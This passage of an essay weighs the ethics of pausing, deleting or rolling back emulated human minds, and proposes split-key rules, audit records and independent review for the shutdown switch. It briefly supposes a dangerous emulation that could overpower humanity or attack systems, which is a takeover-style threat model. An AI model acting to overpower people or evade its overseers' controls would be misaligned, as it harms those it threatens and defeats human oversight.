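OpenMind's best reply is that the alternative is worse, because without this treatment an unsafe emulation might overpower humanity, or a less scrupulous rival might build one first. Bradley and Saad answer that people have often committed atrocities against outsiders in the name of a greater good, and that companies will create the race they fear if they all use their rivals as an excuse.

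That is a good answer to the point about rivals. It is less convincing when a dangerous emulation is already running, because the people in danger usually didn't build it. If the engineer is about to disable a hospital's computers, the patients still have a claim to protection, even if his employer was reckless. The recklessness is a better reason to make the employer pay for his safekeeping afterwards.

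Bradley and Saad also doubt that backups would excuse OpenMind, because it is unclear when the company should save Emma and someone could delete the backups later. These problems are serious with thousands of half-formed prototypes but smaller with one adult emulation, whose operators can save it at the moment they stop it.

### What each kind of shutdown takes away

Sandberg told Live Science that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and it permanently ends a person's experience and identity. In an emulation, these harms can occur separately. He describes a "partial death", in which an emulation is destroyed and then restored from its last backup, without the memories it had formed since.

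| Act | What the emulation loses | Nearest human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the body | Sensation and the ability to act, while it stays awake | Paralysing someone who is conscious |
| Pausing | Time with other people | A general anaesthetic of unknown length |
| Cutting the power without saving | The same, and every memory since the last save | An anaesthetic followed by amnesia |
| Deleting | All its memories since the scan, and its future | Killing |

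Disabling the body looks like the mildest of these, but for a fast emulation it may be the cruellest.

The harm done by a power cut depends on how old the backup is. If it is a few hours old, the emulation loses about as much memory as a patient given certain sedatives, and hardly anyone thinks that part of that patient has died. But an emulated teacher restored from a five-year-old backup would not know her closest friend if they had met since it was made, and the friend might reasonably feel that someone had died.

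Deleting an emulation painlessly could still do it serious harm. Gizmodo, reporting Sandberg's views, says researchers would have to consider the ethics of euthanising conscious software, because death would end its experiences.

### Whether a pause is like sleep, detention or death

A paused emulation is more like a frozen brain than a sleeping one, since a sleeping brain is active and wakes by itself. Chalmers discusses a brain that technicians freeze soon after death and later revive. He finds it natural to say that the person has survived, as if waking from a long coma. A paused emulation should be in better condition than a frozen brain, since its saved state records everything needed to run the model.

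*Killed by bad philosophy* describes an imagined conversation between a patient and a doctor before an operation. Surgeons will cool the patient's brain to 10°C, a temperature at which neurons stop communicating, and stop blood flow for an hour. The patient asks whether they will be dead for that hour, and the doctor concedes that they will meet most of the legal requirements for death. Surgeons use this kind of deep cooling in some real operations, and nobody treats the patients who wake up as new people.

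The way a computer works also suggests that a pause is not death. An emulation always runs in separate time steps, and a pause only lengthens the gap between two of them. If a gap of a thousandth of a second doesn't end a life, it is hard to see why a gap of a week would, as long as the next step eventually comes. Chalmers regards unbroken consciousness as a very strong reason to think that a person continues, and a pause breaks it, but so does a deep anaesthetic.

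Some people will worry more if the emulation resumes on different machines. On what Chalmers calls the pessimistic view, an uploaded person is not the original but at best a kind of twin. Someone who holds this view might say the same of an emulation moved between computers. But an emulation in a data centre may move to new chips whenever old ones fail, so they would have to say that it dies regularly. If an emulation shares the worry, operators can try to resume it on the same machines.

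A pause resembles detention because it holds someone against their will. Unlike a prisoner, a paused emulation doesn't experience the time that passes or get any older, but the people it knows do. After a ten-year pause, the teacher's daughter is ten years older and may have stopped waiting. A paused emulation also can't write letters or see a lawyer, as a prisoner can. Bradley and Saad argue that it is wrong to imprison an innocent person however much freedom they have inside the prison. Similarly, being painless doesn't excuse an unjust pause.

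For the emulation, a pause that never ends is no different from deletion, and the risk that a pause will never end grows with time. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the company loses the file, goes bankrupt or decides to delete it, the chance that the emulation still exists after 34 years is about 50 per cent. A keyholder who pauses someone indefinitely to avoid a hard decision is therefore already making part of it, by accepting a growing risk that the person will never run again.

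### When another copy is running

*Can software suffer?* (2014), a publisher's summary of Sandberg's paper, raises but does not answer the question of what happens if someone kills one version of an emulation and leaves others running. Kent's *Replication Ethics* (2019) considers the related question of how much value there is in creating the same life more than once.

In Kent's thought experiment, Alice is 21 and terminally ill, and technicians have just enough time to scan her brain. They can then run her emulated life *N* times, or run one life for each of *N* different people. Every run is cut off from the outside world and uses the same random numbers, so Alice's lives are all identical. On the view Kent calls "replication futility", repeating her life adds no value. On a weaker view, "replication inferiority", it adds some value, but less than a new person's life would. He finds it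 hard to escape the intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be worse than creating a billion different people. Tiny differences between the lives, such as a slightly different shade of red, shouldn't change the answer much.

If replication futility is right, it is hard to say what anyone loses when an operator stops one of two identical runs. But almost no working copies would meet Kent's conditions. Two copies of the teacher, for example, would begin to differ as soon as they met different pupils.

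A young copy has few memories of its own to lose, but deleting it also takes away its future. Even an hour after the split, that future is different from the original's, because the copy would have taught different children and made different friends. Someone who cares mainly about memories will think deletion is almost harmless at first and becomes worse over the years, while someone who thinks death is bad because of the future it takes away will object from the beginning. Bradley and Saad note that on this second view, death could be worse for an emulation than for a human, since the emulation might otherwise have lived indefinitely. After five years apart, deletion is a grave loss on both views.

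Kent also discusses Derek Parfit, who imagined a machine that destroys him and makes two duplicates. Parfit thought this would be about as good as ordinary survival, even though the duplicates would have twice as many years to live between them. If he values the extra years so little before the split, he should not mind much at that point if one duplicate is going to die early. After the split, however, a copy who is about to be deleted knows that the other will carry on without any of her recent memories.

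Deciding when two copies are similar enough for one to be expendable would require a way to measure the distance between lives. Kent has no satisfactory measure, but he suggests that any sensible one might treat all existing humans as infinitely far apart. He warns that arguments to the contrary can be disguised attempts to dehumanise a group. Financial interests could also bias the decision, since a company running 500 copies of an emulated teacher has a financial reason to treat them all as the same person.

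Science may also discover something new about identity. Kent compares this to how learning about DNA changed people's understanding of fatherhood. If the company had paused its surplus teachers, it could act on such a discovery.

### Stopping an emulation for its own good

Doctors can generally treat an unconscious or severely confused patient without consent if the treatment is urgent and in the patient's interests, but they should do no more than necessary until the patient can decide. The teacher is in severe pain and can't follow a sentence, so her builders can pause her on the same grounds, and they shouldn't wait for a committee to meet first.

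Emergency medicine gives much less support for deleting the teacher. The usual argument for ending a dying patient's life is that nothing else will end the suffering, but pausing the teacher will end hers.

Sandberg thinks that poor early scans may produce brain-damaged emulations whom people have a duty to look after, and that it may be wrong to switch them off. Live Science reports that it is uncertain whether scientists could store such an emulation and try to make a better version. Storing it seems acceptable if they intend to return to it. If the teacher's builders correct their model, they should first try it with her latest saved state. Starting again from the scan would be easier, but someone very like her would then live her life while she stayed in the archive. Once she is well, she can decide whether to keep her memories of the pain.

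A malfunction alone does not justify a pause. Suppose an error in the model has made an emulation kinder than its donor. The emulation is lucid, harms nobody and likes the way it is. Adults who understand their situation can refuse medical treatment even when their doctors think the decision is foolish, and this emulation has as good a claim to refuse a repair.

The donor could try to settle these questions by signing an agreement before the scan. Whether the donor can consent for the emulation seems to depend on whether the two are the same person. On what Chalmers calls the optimistic view, they are, so the agreement is like an advance directive, in which patients say how they want doctors to treat them if they become too ill to decide. On the pessimistic view, they are different people, so the donor is deciding for somebody else, as a parent does for a child.

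The two views lead to much the same rules. Patients can change an advance directive while they are still able to decide. Parents can agree to an operation that their child needs, but not to the child's death because an employer has no more work. On either view, the donor's signature helps to justify pausing a confused emulation to treat it, but not deleting a lucid one that objects.

Bradley and Saad are sceptical that consent could excuse what OpenMind does to Emma. Nobody could have asked her before the process that formed her mind, and she couldn't give informed consent to a process that depended on deceiving her. Her mind also changes so much that her agreement at one stage is little evidence that she would agree at the next. The teacher is in a better position, because she had an adult mind before the scan and her builders have no need to lie to her. But she will change too, so they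 should ask her again when she is well, and every few years after that. She could also instruct them in advance to ignore her protests if she becomes confused, as some people with recurring mental illness do.

### Stopping an emulation to protect others

The engineer isn't ill, so his employer needs a different justification. Under the usual ethical tests, defensive force must be necessary, proportionate to the threat, and a response to an imminent attack.

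Deleting an emulated person is almost never necessary, because pausing him stops a running copy just as completely. Once paused, he threatens nobody, so deleting him would be a punishment or a convenience. The hardest case is when someone is about to seize his file and run it. Even then, deleting him would be like killing a kidnapped engineer so that his captors can't use his skills. His employer should first try to move the file or lock it.

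The test of proportion also favours a pause. Suppose that deletion would do the engineer 1,000 units of harm and a week's pause would do him 1. The keyholder thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the engineer is about to do 100 units of harm to others. The expected harm is 10 units, which is ten times the harm of the pause and a hundredth of the harm of deletion. Keyholders will often have to act on odds like these, because most alarms about rare dangers are false.

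The requirement that an attack be imminent is harder to apply to a fast emulation. People normally have to wait until an attack is close before they use force in self-defence, because until then they might be mistaken, or might be able to leave or call the police. At a speed-up of 100, an attack that the engineer plans to begin in a week of his own time is less than two hours away for his manager, who may not get a better chance to stop him.

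It therefore makes sense to let a keyholder pause an emulation early, on reasonable suspicion. Letting the keyholder delete it on the same grounds would be frightening, because that would allow the kind of killing that Bradley and Saad compare to assassinating scientists. Similarly, police can arrest a suspect on evidence that would never justify shooting him.

Copies complicate the question of guilt. Sandberg wonders whether every copy would be legally responsible for what the person did before the copying. Any copy of the engineer made after he formed his plan shares it, so the keyholder has a reason to pause all of those copies. His saved state from a year earlier predates the plan, so deleting it would destroy someone innocent. The company could restart that version, but it should give him a different job, since the same temptation might lead to the same result.

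### What a keyholder could do with the switch

A keyholder can abuse the switch just by threatening to press it. An employer, for example, may be able to make an emulation work through the night by threatening to delete it. Bradley and Saad doubt that paying Emma would make her work fair, because she can't leave or look for another job. They compare paying her to paying slaves or prisoners, which is better than not paying them but doesn't make the arrangement just.

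Switching off an emulation can also silence a witness. A company could pause an emulation until a trial is over, or even erase what it knows. If an emulated engineer discovers on Tuesday that his employer is cheating its customers, the employer can restart him from Monday's backup, and he will not remember what he found.

Saved states allow a subtler abuse. Suppose that the company wants the teacher to sign a bad contract, and any one argument has a 5 per cent chance of persuading her. A human would soon grow suspicious of repeated attempts. The company can restart her from the same state after each refusal and try something new. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

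1 − 0.95^100

or about 99.4 per cent. She will remember only the conversation in which she agreed. An emulation's consent or confession is therefore worth little unless somebody independent can confirm how many times the operators ran the conversation.

### Rules for using the switch

*Sims and Vulnerability* argues that protecting emulations is more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics, and that several competing institutions are more likely to succeed than one central authority. That supports giving keys to separate organisations, but the benefit depends on whether they must act together. Suppose that each keyholder responds in time to 90 per cent of emergencies and has a 5 per cent chance each year of trying to misuse the switch. If they act independently, the results are:

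| Who can use the switch | Emergencies stopped in time | Chance of misuse each year |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 90 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Either of two keyholders | 99 per cent | Nearly 10 per cent |
| Two keyholders together | 81 per cent | 0.25 per cent |

Either keyholder should be able to pause an emulation, because speed matters and a pause is reversible. Both should have to agree before anyone deletes it, restores an earlier state or extends the pause beyond, say, three days. If they can't agree by then, the operators should restart the emulation, but they can run it at human speed without a network connection while the keyholders try to agree.

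An outside body should keep a record of every pause, restart and change to the saved state, with the name of the person responsible and the reason. The record must include repeated restarts from the same state, or the trick with the contract won't show up in it. The emulation should be able to read the record. Threats won't appear there, so the emulation also needs a private way to contact someone outside the company. Bradley and Saad think a welfare officer inside OpenMind to defend Emma's interests may well be necessary but is far from enough, since much of what affects her happens elsewhere.

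Every pause should lead to a review by people who don't work for the owner. They should hear from the emulation, running in isolation. It should also have a human advocate to prepare its case while it is paused. If the reviewers find that the keyholder acted in bad faith, that person should lose the key.

The owner should also have a duty to keep the emulation's file and restart him once the reason for the pause is gone. At $500 for each 30-terabyte disk, the 334 disks for a 10-petabyte emulation would cost $167,000, or about $33,000 a year if they last five years. That is little for a company that could afford the computers to run the engineer. The company could put the money into a trust before starting him, in case it goes bankrupt. Running him again costs far more than storing him, so an emulation whose owner has gone bankrupt may have to wait until computing is cheaper. If he never gives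 up his plan, he could still live in a closed simulated environment, which is a harsh sentence but keeps him alive.

### What the law says now

No human emulations exist yet, and no country appears to have a law about them. Courts would probably treat the files as property. An owner who deleted the teacher would be unlikely to face a homicide charge, because homicide laws protect living human beings. A stranger who did it might be guilty of damaging computer data. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person, and a court there would have to decide whether an emulated human counts as artificial intelligence. The European Union's data protection rules don't cover the dead, so they might stop protecting a brain scan once the scanning kills the donor.

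Sandberg expects copying to cause trouble in almost every other area of law. If a married woman who has signed a contract is copied, it is unclear whether both copies are bound by the contract or married to her husband. Large numbers of copies could swing an election. It is also unclear whether an inactive backup would be entitled to a share of the original's property, which matters to a paused emulation that needs money to pay for its storage.

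Bradley and Saad recommend legal protection for AI systems that may have moral interests, and cite the gradual extension of such protection to animals. Animals are a useful precedent because cruelty laws protect them without making them citizens or settling what they feel. A law could likewise require a court's permission to delete an emulation's last saved state, without first deciding whether the emulation is a person.
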